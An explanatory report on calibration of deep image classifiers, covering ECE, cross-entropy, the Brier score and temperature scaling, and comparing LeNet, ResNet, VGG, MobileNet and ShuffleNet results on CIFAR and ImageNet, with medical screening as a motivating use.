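# Calibration of deep image classifiers: why higher accuracy does not guarantee trustworthy confidence

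## What calibrated confidence is and how it is measured

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as benign or malignant. Nearly all current classifiers are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure tunes these numbers on pictures that people have already labeled with the correct class. For each new picture, the network outputs a label and a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that most users read as the probability that the label is right. Accuracy is the share of labels that are right. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a network is well calibrated, 80% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 are correct. A network's accuracy can improve while its calibration gets worse, or the reverse.

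The problem of judging stated confidence is older than neural networks and also applies to a weather forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, remarked that the grading of weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, counts 82 major metrics, but experiments on image classifiers mostly rely on a handful.

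### From logits to a label and a confidence

The last layer of a network with $K$ classes produces $K$ raw scores, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, which can be any real numbers. The predicted label is the class with the largest logit. To turn the logits into probabilities the network applies the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the scores add up to one. The confidence is the largest resulting probability, which is that of the predicted label.

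If three classes have logits 4, 2 and 0, their exponentials are 54.6, 7.39 and 1, which add up to 62.99. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, so the network predicts the first class with confidence 0.867. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, and a class whose logit is 2 higher than another's always has about 7.4 times the probability.

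Softmax outputs add up to one whatever the logits are, but nothing in the formula ties an output of 0.867 to how often the network is right. Researchers can determine whether the outputs can be read as probabilities only by testing the network on labelled images from outside its training set.

Calibration matters once someone acts on a model's confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a diagnosis network that should pass a patient on to a doctor when its confidence is low. A Dutch team tried a version of this on past screening mammograms. According to *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, the AI model alone decided the 38% of exams where its prediction was rated certain, radiologists read the others twice, and the rates of recall and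 cancer detection barely changed. The team used a separate measure of certainty. Sarah Verboom, one of the researchers, explained that the model's probability of malignancy was not always a good guide because deep networks tend to be overconfident.

The rule for handing cases over can be a single threshold. In *Confidence-based classification of clinically significant prostate cancer on biparametric MRI*, a classifier kept the 1,861 of 2,303 images on which its confidence reached 0.8 and rejected the other 442 as uncertain. That confidence came from Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats the prediction with random parts of the network switched off, rather than from a single softmax output. If confidence matches accuracy, so that predictions made with 0.8 confidence are correct 80% of the time, a clinic can estimate in advance how many mistakes such a rule will let through. Otherwise, the clinic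 has to set the threshold by trial and error.

### The definition, the diagram and the error

Write $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted label, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

A network is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy, and underconfident when its confidence is below its accuracy. The same network can be both, at different levels of confidence.

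Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, not of a single one. A single prediction is either right or wrong, so any confidence strictly between 0 and 1 differs from the outcome. A confidence of 0.7, for example, is off by 0.3 if the prediction is right and by 0.7 if it is wrong. But as Lane points out, ten predictions with confidence 0.7 are perfectly calibrated if seven of them are correct.

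The definition covers only the top class, but there are stricter versions. Class-wise calibration requires the probabilities for each class, taken separately, to match how often that class occurs. Full calibration requires the whole list of probabilities to be right at once. For example, a skin-lesion classifier might be correct on 70% of the cases it labels harmless with confidence 0.7. It would pass the top-class test on those cases even if it divided the remaining 0.3 wrongly between melanoma and a wart, an error that would matter to a dermatologist. Top-class calibration is still the most common form, and "calibration" in this report refers to it unless a source measures something else.

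Accuracy at a single confidence value, such as 0.8, cannot be computed directly because confidence varies continuously and hardly any two predictions share exactly the same value. The standard solution is to group predictions of similar confidence into bins. If $M$ bins of equal width cover the range from 0 to 1, $B_m$ is the set of predictions whose confidence falls in the $m$-th bin. The bin's accuracy, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, is the share of those predictions that are correct, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence.

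A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. If a model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Guo and colleagues note that the diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may represent five images or five thousand.

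The expected calibration error, or ECE, puts those weights back in and reduces the diagram to one number:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of predictions and $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$. An ECE of 0.05, which many papers print as 5%, means that confidence and accuracy differ by five percentage points on average across the bins. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins, but the ECE can change with the number of bins, $M$. Because ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, an overconfident network and an underconfident one can have the same ECE. Telling them apart requires the diagram or the signed gaps.

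### Two classifiers on 1,000 images

Suppose two classifiers, A and B, label the same 1,000 images. To keep the arithmetic simple, each uses only two levels of confidence.

| Model | Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 500 | 310 | 0.62 | −0.02 |
| A | 0.80 | 500 | 390 | 0.78 | +0.02 |
| B | 0.80 | 400 | 240 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
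| B | 0.98 | 600 | 540 | 0.90 | +0.08 |

Model A gets 700 images right, an accuracy of 70%. Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.02. Model B gets 780 right, or 78%, and its ECE is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.08 = 0.128. B is more accurate, but its calibration error is more than six times as large.

Suppose a clinic sends every image with confidence below 0.9 to a doctor. With B, it accepts the predictions for 600 images without review. Their confidence of 0.98 implies 12 mistakes, but there are 60. With A, no prediction reaches 0.9, so the doctor reviews every image. A therefore saves no work, but it doesn't mislead the clinic.

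B's confidence values are wrong, but it separates the images it finds easy from those it finds hard better than A does, so it is not necessarily the worse model. B is right on 90% of the images to which it gives high confidence and on 60% of the rest, while the accuracies of A's two groups differ less, at 62% and 78%. A clinic that knew the true figure of 90% could decide whether 60 mistakes in 600 were tolerable, and might well prefer B.

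### Cross-entropy and the Brier score

ECE cannot register that advantage. Two other measures can, because they grade each prediction separately, without bins. Cross-entropy, also known as negative log-likelihood or NLL, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true class, averaged over images:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{i, y_i}$$

where $y_i$ is the true class of image $i$. It is also the usual training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. The Brier score, which goes back to Brier's paper of 1950, is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth:

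$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

where $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Conventions differ. Some authors, Lane among them, also divide both measures by the number of classes, so on a problem with 1,000 classes two papers can print values a thousand times apart for the same network.

For the image with probabilities 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, cross-entropy is 0.143 and the Brier score is 0.032 if the first class is the true one. If the second class is true, they rise to 2.143 and 1.531. The Brier score can never exceed 2, but cross-entropy has no upper limit and becomes infinite when the true class gets probability zero. A few confident mistakes can therefore dominate cross-entropy, and Lane warns that some of these "mistakes" may be errors in the labels.

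Both measures are proper scoring rules, which means that their expected value is lowest when the network reports the true probabilities. They are therefore sound measures of calibration, but they don't measure calibration alone. In *CalArena*, a large benchmark of methods for correcting confidence, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) stress that a proper score is the sum of calibration error and refinement error, so a lower score may come from a reduction in either. Refinement error is the loss that would remain after the best possible correction of the probabilities.

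Models A and B can be compared by the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the predicted label is right and 0 if it is wrong. A scores 0.204 and B scores 0.170. Lower is better, so B does better despite its worse calibration. Miscalibration contributes only 0.0004 to A's score and refinement error contributes 0.2036, compared with about 0.020 and 0.150 for B. Replacing B's confidence of 0.80 with 0.60 and its 0.98 with 0.90 would eliminate its calibration error and lower its score to 0.150 without changing any predicted label.

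A classifier can also be well calibrated but inaccurate, so a low ECE alone does not show that it is good. Suppose a classifier gives every image the same probabilities, equal to the share of each class in the data. Berta and colleagues observe that such a constant prediction is roughly calibrated but cannot tell the classes apart. On a test set with ten equally common classes, it has confidence 0.1, accuracy 10% and an ECE of zero.

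### Why accuracy cannot settle calibration

Accuracy depends only on which logit is largest, while confidence also depends on how far it exceeds the others. The logits (4, 2, 0) give a confidence of 0.867. Halving them lowers it to 0.665 and doubling them raises it to 0.982, but the predicted label is the first class in all three cases. Multiplying all of a network's logits by the same positive number on every image therefore leaves its accuracy unchanged, but can take its calibration from good to terrible.

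Suppose a network gives the logits (4, 2, 0) to 1,000 different images, of which 665 belong to the first class, 245 to the second and 90 to the third. Dividing the logits by a number $T$ then has these effects:

| $T$ | Logits after division | Confidence | Accuracy | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (8, 4, 0) | 0.982 | 0.665 | 1.718 |
| 1 | (4, 2, 0) | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.993 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 0.665 | 0.665 | 0.833 |

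The original network is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Dividing its logits by 2 removes the gap. Cross-entropy is also lowest when the divisor is 2, as expected for a proper scoring rule.

The table is in effect a small case of temperature scaling, the best-known form of recalibration, which means adjusting the probabilities of a finished network with held-out data. Guo and colleagues write the new confidence as

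$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k / T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j / T}}$$

with one temperature $T > 0$ for all classes and all images. They choose $T$ by minimising cross-entropy on labelled images set aside for the purpose, and leave the network itself alone. A temperature above 1 softens the probabilities; as $T$ grows without limit the confidence sinks towards $1/K$, an even spread over the classes. A temperature below 1 sharpens them, and as $T$ approaches 0 the confidence goes to 1. Since division by a positive number preserves the order of the logits, no label changes.

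Temperature scaling adjusts confidence with a single parameter, so it cannot correct every calibration error. Model A is slightly underconfident at 0.60 and slightly overconfident at 0.80. Every temperature moves both groups in the same direction, so none can correct both. Experiments are needed to determine how much this limits the method on real networks.

### The benchmark datasets

Most of those experiments use one or more of four public collections of labelled images. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes the two smallest:

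- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes of animals and vehicles, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.
- CIFAR-100 has the same size and format but 100 classes, which leaves only 500 training images for each.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) consists of digits cropped from Google Street View photographs, also at 32 × 32 pixels; the catalogue of the machine-learning library TensorFlow lists 73,257 training images, 26,032 test images and 531,131 extra ones.
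- ImageNet, in the version that researchers generally use, has photographs in 1,000 classes, among them 120 breeds of dog. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) gives its size as 1,281,167 training, 50,000 validation and 100,000 test images.

ImageNet's makers checked 1,500 of their test images by hand and found five wrong labels. At that rate, around 170 of the validation images would be mislabeled, and each could give a confident network a very large cross-entropy.

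Recalibration also needs images that were not used for training, because a temperature fitted on the training images would reflect how the network behaves on images it has already learned from. Guo and colleagues held back 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR training images for fitting the temperature. For ImageNet, they split the data outside the training set into 25,000 images for fitting and 25,000 for testing.

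## LeNet against ResNet: the 2017 finding that accuracy rose while calibration fell

In 2005 Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana reported that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. In 2017 Guo and colleagues tested the much larger networks that had since become standard in image classification and found them poorly calibrated. Their first figure compares a five-layer LeNet, a design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. ResNet is a newer design in which shortcut connections add a layer's input to its output. LeNet's average confidence is close to its accuracy. The ResNet classifies far more images correctly, but its average confidence is well above its accuracy.

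### Test error beside calibration error

All the image classifiers in the study are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture, each responding to one kind of pattern. Besides LeNet and plain ResNets, Guo and colleagues trained three variants. A ResNet with stochastic depth skips random layers during training, a Wide ResNet has more filters in each layer, and a DenseNet feeds each layer the outputs of many earlier ones. They trained each design with the settings its inventors had published.

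On SVHN, the researchers trained on 598,388 images, kept another 6,000 for recalibration and tested on 26,032. They also used photographs of 200 bird species and 196 types of car. These two datasets have only about 6,000 and 8,000 training images, so they started with a ResNet already trained on ImageNet and trained it further.

The table lists their ECE figures, computed with 15 bins before any recalibration, alongside the test errors from their supplement. The last column is ECE divided by test error, and "SD" stands for stochastic depth.

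| Dataset | Network | Test error (%) | ECE (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet-5 | 44.92 | 4.85 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-40 | 26.45 | 10.37 | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 SD | 24.91 | 12.67 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet-32 | 28.00 | 15.00 | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 27.83 | 16.53 | 0.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet-5 | 15.57 | 3.02 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-40 | 5.91 | 3.28 | 0.55 |
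| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 SD | 5.64 | 4.12 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-32 | 6.96 | 4.52 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 6.21 | 4.60 | 0.74 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet-161 | 22.57 | 6.28 | 0.28 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 22.31 | 5.48 | 0.25 |
| SVHN | ResNet-152 SD | 1.98 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Birds | ResNet-50 | 22.54 | 9.19 | 0.41 |
| Cars | ResNet-50 | 14.28 | 4.30 | 0.30 |

On CIFAR-100, replacing LeNet with ResNet-110 cuts classification error from 44.92% to 27.83% but more than triples the ECE. In the ResNet's worst bin, confidence and accuracy differ by 35.5 percentage points, compared with 10.25 in LeNet's. On CIFAR-10, the same change more than halves classification error but raises ECE only from 3.02% to 4.6%.

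However, the pattern depends heavily on LeNet. Among the four newer designs on CIFAR-100, the two with the lowest error (the stochastic-depth ResNet and the DenseNet) also have the lowest ECE, and the same two have the lowest error and ECE on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the slightly more accurate network is also better calibrated. The table therefore shows that one small network from 1998 was better calibrated than its successors, but not that every gain in accuracy worsens calibration. By 2021, other researchers were reporting newer families of networks that were both accurate and well calibrated.

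ResNet-110's probabilities are still better overall than LeNet's, even with its overconfidence uncorrected. Its cross-entropy on the test images, where lower is better, is 1.498 against LeNet's 1.664 on CIFAR-100, and 0.329 against 0.469 on CIFAR-10. The ResNet's better separation of the classes outweighs the damage from its inflated confidence.

### Why the dataset matters so much

ECE in the table ranges from 0.44% on SVHN to 16.53% on CIFAR-100. Guo and colleagues attribute the low ECE on SVHN to the low error on that dataset, and say the ratio of ECE to error is comparable to the ratio on other datasets.

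We would expect such a link because a network's error rate limits how overconfident it can be. If a network is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so the ECE cannot exceed 1 minus the accuracy, which is the error rate. A network that gets 2% of its images wrong can therefore be overconfident by at most two percentage points on average. The ratio of ECE to error rate measures how much of that maximum the network reaches. It is 0 for a calibrated network and 1 for a network that gives every image a confidence of 1.

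Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, tracked a network's calibration during training. They trained a small Vision Transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and relates them to one another, on 10,000 synthetic pictures of cars and trucks. Early in training, the network got more than 20% of the test images wrong, but its ECE was below 0.05 on both training and test images. As training continued, the error and ECE on the training images fell towards zero. The test error did not, and ECE on the test images rose until it was close to the test error. They note that with unlimited training, test ECE would equal test error for any network large enough to fit its training images perfectly.

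By this measure, ResNet-110 came closer to being certain of every prediction on CIFAR-10 (0.74) than on CIFAR-100 (0.59), although its ECE on CIFAR-10 is less than a third as large. The SVHN ratio of 0.22 is only loosely comparable, since it is close to the ImageNet figures but far below those of the newer networks on CIFAR.

Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, provide a cleaner check by training the same 32-layer ResNet on three of these datasets. Its error was 5.00% on SVHN, 9.54% on CIFAR-10 and 35.36% on CIFAR-100, and its ECE was 3.03%, 6.43% and 19.53%, respectively. ECE varies more than sixfold, but the ratio of ECE to error stays between 0.55 and 0.67, which supports the remark about ratios better than the 2017 table does. The results also show that the 0.44% ECE is not a fixed property of SVHN, since ECE was nearly seven times as high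 with a different ResNet and about a ninth as many training images.

### Depth, width, batch normalization and weight decay

LeNet and ResNet-110 differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show what caused the drop in calibration. Guo and colleagues therefore varied four features one at a time and plotted error and ECE for each.

Guo and colleagues first tested the effect of network size. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-100, increasing the number of layers with 64 filters per layer, then increasing the number of filters with the depth fixed at 14 layers. Both changes can lower the error, but both raised ECE substantially. Even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated. Guo and colleagues suggest that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce its training loss further only by becoming more confident, and that a larger network can reduce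 the loss more in this way.

Batch normalization rescales the numbers passing between layers so that their average and spread stay steady over each batch of training images, which makes very deep networks much easier to train. When Guo and colleagues added it to a six-layer convolutional network, accuracy improved slightly and calibration got worse. The result held at high and low learning rates (the size of the adjustments made at each training step). They found it hard to say how batch normalization produces the effect.

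The weight decay experiment is the most informative of the four because error and ECE responded differently. Weight decay pulls the network's weights, its adjustable numbers, slightly towards zero at every training step, which discourages it from fitting the training images too closely. In a 110-layer ResNet, error was lowest at an intermediate setting, but ECE kept improving as weight decay increased well beyond that point. ECE rose slightly only at the very end of the range, where Guo and colleagues suspected that such strong decay hampered training. They also note that the best ImageNet models of 2015 used about a tenth of the weight decay of models from earlier years. Designers tuning for accuracy had therefore been reducing a setting that improved calibration.

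Later work also finds that weight decay matters, but suggests a milder conflict with accuracy. *Revisiting Explicit Regularization in Neural Networks for Well-Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty* (2020) conjectures that the usual rate for ResNets, 0.0001, is too small to restrain the network at all. Stronger decay, up to 0.001, improved the likelihood of the true labels. In *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) report results for a 16-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. Without weight decay, the network had an error of 8.08% and an ECE of 0.058. With a rate of 0.00075, chosen for its low cross-entropy on held-out images, the error was 4.91% and the ECE 0.012. Adding a sensible amount of weight decay thus improved both, and a trade-off arises only if decay is increased after the error has stopped falling.

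Guo and colleagues write that they "cannot claim causality", and they leave the explanation to future work. This caution is sensible because each curve comes from only one type of network. More importantly, extra layers, extra filters, batch normalization and weak weight decay can all help a network fit its training images more closely, so the four experiments may reflect a single effect. Carrell and colleagues make a similar argument. In their experiments, the difference in ECE between test and training images never exceeded the difference in error, and ECE on the training images was always close to zero. If they are right, depth or width harms calibration only by widening the gap between training and test performance.

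Model size cannot fully explain overconfidence either. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, proved that logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers that output probabilities, is inherently overconfident. Their proof covers the case where the data follow the logistic model and there are far more examples than parameters, so the classifier lacks the capacity to memorise the data.

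### The probabilities overfit before the labels do

A network overfits when it keeps improving on its training images while getting worse on new ones. Researchers usually look for this in the error rate. Guo and colleagues tracked both test error and test cross-entropy while training a 110-layer ResNet with stochastic depth on CIFAR-100, and found that cross-entropy began to rise while error was still falling.

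The training schedule divided the learning rate by ten at epoch 250 and again at epoch 375, where an epoch is one pass through the training images. Test error and test cross-entropy both dropped at epoch 250, but cross-entropy then rose for the rest of the run. Test error fell from 29% at the epoch with the best cross-entropy on held-out images to 27% at the epoch with the best error. Guo and colleagues conclude that large networks do overfit, but in their probabilities rather than their predicted labels.

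An invented example shows how error can fall while cross-entropy rises. Suppose a network classifies 71 of 100 test images correctly and gives their true classes a probability of 0.8, while the true classes of the other 29 get 0.1. Its cross-entropy is 0.83. Later it classifies 73 correctly, and its predictions are much more confident throughout. True classes now get 0.98 on the images it classifies correctly and 0.01 on the 27 it gets wrong. The error has fallen by two percentage points, but cross-entropy has risen to 1.26. The correct images now add almost nothing to the total, while the wrong ones add nearly twice as much as before.

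Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, found this split in a 50-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. After the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 150, test cross-entropy and ECE both rose. Cross-entropy kept falling on the correctly classified test images, so its overall rise came entirely from the misclassified ones. The network's probabilities became more concentrated on a single class, and its confidence rose on wrong predictions as well as correct ones.

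Guo and colleagues go further and say that the network gains accuracy at the expense of its probabilities, but their curve shows only that the two changes happened during the same stretch of training. The error also didn't fall steadily. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook that reproduces the curve, notes that test error rose by one or two percent after epoch 250. The second cut in the learning rate, at epoch 375, may partly explain the eventual 27% error.

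The gap between training and test calibration has persisted with newer training methods. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) compares several optimizers, the rules for updating a network's weights during training. With the Muon optimizer, ECE fell to nearly zero on the training images but stayed high on the test images, so good calibration on the training set is not evidence of good calibration on other images.

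### One number removes most of the error

The most practical result of the 2017 study was that temperature scaling corrected much of the miscalibration. The method reduced the ECE of ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26% and left the classification error at 27.83%. On ImageNet, it reduced the ECE of ResNet-152 from 5.48% to 1.86%.

A single parameter could improve calibration this much because the ResNet's logits were too large by roughly the same factor everywhere, while their relative sizes still indicated which images were hard. Guo and colleagues tested this with methods that have more parameters. Vector scaling fits a separate multiplier and offset for each class, so it could have corrected classes that were overconfident to different degrees. Its ECE was 1.32%, no better than with the single temperature, and the fitted multipliers were nearly equal. Matrix scaling computes each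 new logit from all the old ones, which takes 10,100 parameters for 100 classes. Guo and colleagues had 5,000 images to fit them on, and ECE rose to 25.49% and the classification error to 38.77%.

The fitted temperature also measures how inflated the logits are. For the 32-layer ResNet of Wang and colleagues, the best temperatures were 1.82 on SVHN, 2.51 on CIFAR-10 and 2.19 on CIFAR-100, so the logits were around twice as large as they should have been. Temperature scaling reduced ECE to between 0.72% and 1.35%. In the CIFAR-100 training run that Guo and colleagues tracked, the best temperature rose throughout, as would be expected if the network's logits kept growing.

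After scaling, the contest between LeNet and ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 looks quite different:

| Network | ECE before (%) | ECE after (%) | Cross-entropy before | Cross-entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 4.85 | 2.02 | 1.664 | 1.656 |
| ResNet-110 | 16.53 | 1.26 | 1.498 | 1.044 |

Temperature scaling does little for LeNet, because most of its cross-entropy comes from failing to tell the classes apart, which changing the temperature cannot fix. Scaling cuts the ResNet's cross-entropy by almost a third and brings its ECE below LeNet's. Anyone with a few thousand spare labelled images therefore had no reason to prefer LeNet for its calibration. The 2017 finding matters mainly to people who use softmax outputs without recalibrating them.

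### Eight exits inside one network

Depth can also be studied without comparing separate networks. MSDNet is a convolutional network with a classifier, or exit, attached to each of several layers, so that easy images can leave early and save computation. Whether an image may leave depends on the confidence at that exit, which makes calibration a practical concern. Mofakhami, Bayat and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models*, trained an MSDNet with eight exits on CIFAR-100, minimising the average cross-entropy of all eight together, and measured each one:

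| Exit | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| First | 65.08 | 0.062 |
| Second | 66.59 | 0.083 |
| Third | 69.24 | 0.089 |
| Fourth | 71.67 | 0.091 |
| Fifth | 73.01 | 0.107 |
| Sixth | 74.17 | 0.102 |
| Seventh | 74.68 | 0.119 |
| Eighth | 74.92 | 0.139 |

Accuracy rises by almost ten points from the first exit to the last, while ECE more than doubles. All eight exits were trained on the same images in the same run, so differences in data or training schedule cannot explain the trend. Towards the end, accuracy gains shrink relative to the increase in ECE. The eighth layer raises accuracy by a quarter of a point and ECE by 0.020.

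Even so, the number of layers does not determine the calibration error. Mofakhami and colleagues also trained a smaller MSDNet with four layers, whose last exit reached 71.40% accuracy with an ECE of 0.117. The fourth exit of the large network is at the same depth and has similar accuracy (71.67%), but its ECE is 0.091. Perhaps a classifier in the middle of a network is less able to inflate its logits because it shares its layers with later exits.

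They report a steeper rise for a 12-layer Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10, from an ECE of 0.051 at the first exit to 0.299 at the last. These figures need some caution because the last exit classifies 79.25% of the images correctly, an error rate of about 0.21, and a network that is overconfident throughout cannot have an ECE above its error rate.

A second Vision Transformer, pretrained on a much larger image collection before training on ImageNet, behaved differently again. Its early exits were underconfident, and its confidence rose smoothly with depth, overtaking accuracy only after the ninth of twelve layers. Through much of the network, rising confidence therefore brought it closer to accuracy.

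## VGG, MobileNet, ResNet and Xception compared on the same datasets

The 2017 comparison was between a small network from 1998 and much larger successors. People choosing a pretrained classifier usually pick from a few convolutional families with similar accuracy, so it is more useful for them to know whether some of these families are better calibrated than others.

### How the designs differ

VGG is a stack of convolutional layers with 3 × 3 filters, in which each layer feeds only the next. The number in a name such as VGG-16 is how many layers have trainable weights. ResNet adds shortcut connections so that each block of layers only has to compute a correction to its input, which makes much deeper networks trainable.

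MobileNet and Xception replace ordinary convolutions with depthwise separable convolutions, which need less computation. An ordinary filter combines all of a layer's input channels at once, where each channel is the map of responses from one filter in the previous layer. A depthwise separable convolution first applies one 3 × 3 filter to each channel separately, then mixes the channels with 1 × 1 filters. With 128 input and 128 output channels, this takes 17,536 weights instead of 147,456. MobileNet uses the smaller size to fit on phones, while Xception is a full-sized network designed for accuracy. ShuffleNetV2, also designed for phones, processes only some of its channels at each step and then shuffles the channels.

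### Accuracy and ECE on CIFAR

Vasilev and D'yakonov (2023) compared these four families in *Calibration of Neural Networks*. They downloaded trained networks from public collections and measured each on 5,000 CIFAR test images, keeping the other 5,000 for recalibration. The table gives their accuracy and ECE (15 bins, before recalibration) for each network, along with the ratio of ECE to error rate, which was calculated for this report. A label such as "×0.5" gives the number of channels relative to the standard version. All the VGG networks use batch normalization.

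| Dataset | Network | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | ECE / error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-11 | 91.96 | 1.87 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-13 | 93.86 | 1.41 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 93.52 | 1.86 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | 93.76 | 2.15 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | 93.42 | 2.92 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 92.54 | 2.51 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | 93.24 | 2.67 | 0.39 |
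| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 93.44 | 2.50 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-11 | 69.96 | 15.86 | 0.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-13 | 73.90 | 14.06 | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 73.30 | 19.33 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-19 | 73.14 | 20.17 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2 ×0.5 | 70.32 | 12.69 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2 ×1.0 | 73.34 | 11.77 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2 ×1.4 | 76.22 | 9.66 | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-20 | 67.80 | 11.21 | 0.35 |
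| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-32 | 69.10 | 13.95 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-44 | 70.82 | 14.99 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-56 | 72.04 | 14.72 | 0.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | ShuffleNetV2 ×0.5 | 66.86 | 12.93 | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | ShuffleNetV2 ×1.0 | 71.58 | 11.68 | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-100 | ShuffleNetV2 ×1.5 | 73.60 | 9.86 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-100 | ShuffleNetV2 ×2.0 | 74.92 | 7.68 | 0.31 |

On CIFAR-100, the more accurate model in a family is sometimes worse calibrated, as reported in 2017, and sometimes better calibrated. ResNet-56 is 4.2 percentage points more accurate than ResNet-20, but its ECE is 3.5 points higher. VGG-16 is 3.3 points more accurate than VGG-11, and its ECE is higher by about the same amount. In contrast, the widest ShuffleNetV2 is eight points more accurate than the narrowest and has a lower ECE, 7.68% against 12.93%. MobileNetV2 also improves in both accuracy and ECE as it gets wider.

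Among the 105 possible pairs of the 15 CIFAR-100 networks, the more accurate network has the higher ECE in 42 and the lower ECE in 63. The Spearman rank correlation between accuracy and ECE, which ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical orders, is −0.30. It is −0.29 across the study's 13 CIFAR-10 networks, which include five of other designs. With so few networks, chance is an unlikely explanation only for coefficients above roughly 0.5 in absolute value, so neither coefficient shows a relationship in either direction.

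A weak overall correlation can hide strong trends within families. Among the MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2 networks the coefficient is exactly −1, because each gain in accuracy comes with a lower ECE. Among the four ResNets it is +0.8. Three or four networks per family is very little evidence, but *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) found the same pattern in 523 pretrained ImageNet networks. Most families had a strong positive or negative correlation between accuracy and ECE, even though the correlation across all the networks was close to zero. ECE rose with size and accuracy in the convolutional family DLA but fell with size in the transformer family XCiT.

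The ratios in the last column help show whether a change in ECE comes from a change in the error rate or in overconfidence relative to that rate. For MobileNetV2 the ratio stays between 0.41 and 0.44, so its ECE falls mainly because it makes fewer mistakes, which leaves less room for overconfidence. The widest ShuffleNetV2 is also less overconfident relative to its error rate, with a ratio of 0.31. The ratio for the ResNets rises from 0.35 to 0.53 as layers are added, in line with the depth experiment of Guo and colleagues. Their finding that extra width raises ECE doesn't hold for MobileNetV2 or ShuffleNetV2.

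VGG-16 and the standard MobileNetV2 have almost identical accuracy on CIFAR-100, differing by two correct answers out of 5,000, but their ECEs are 19.33% and 11.77%. Temperature scaling removes most of this difference, reducing the ECEs to 4.18% and 3.78%. Across all 15 networks, the ECE range shrinks from 7.68–20.17% to 2.22–5.84%, and the narrowest ShuffleNetV2 moves from eighth place to first.

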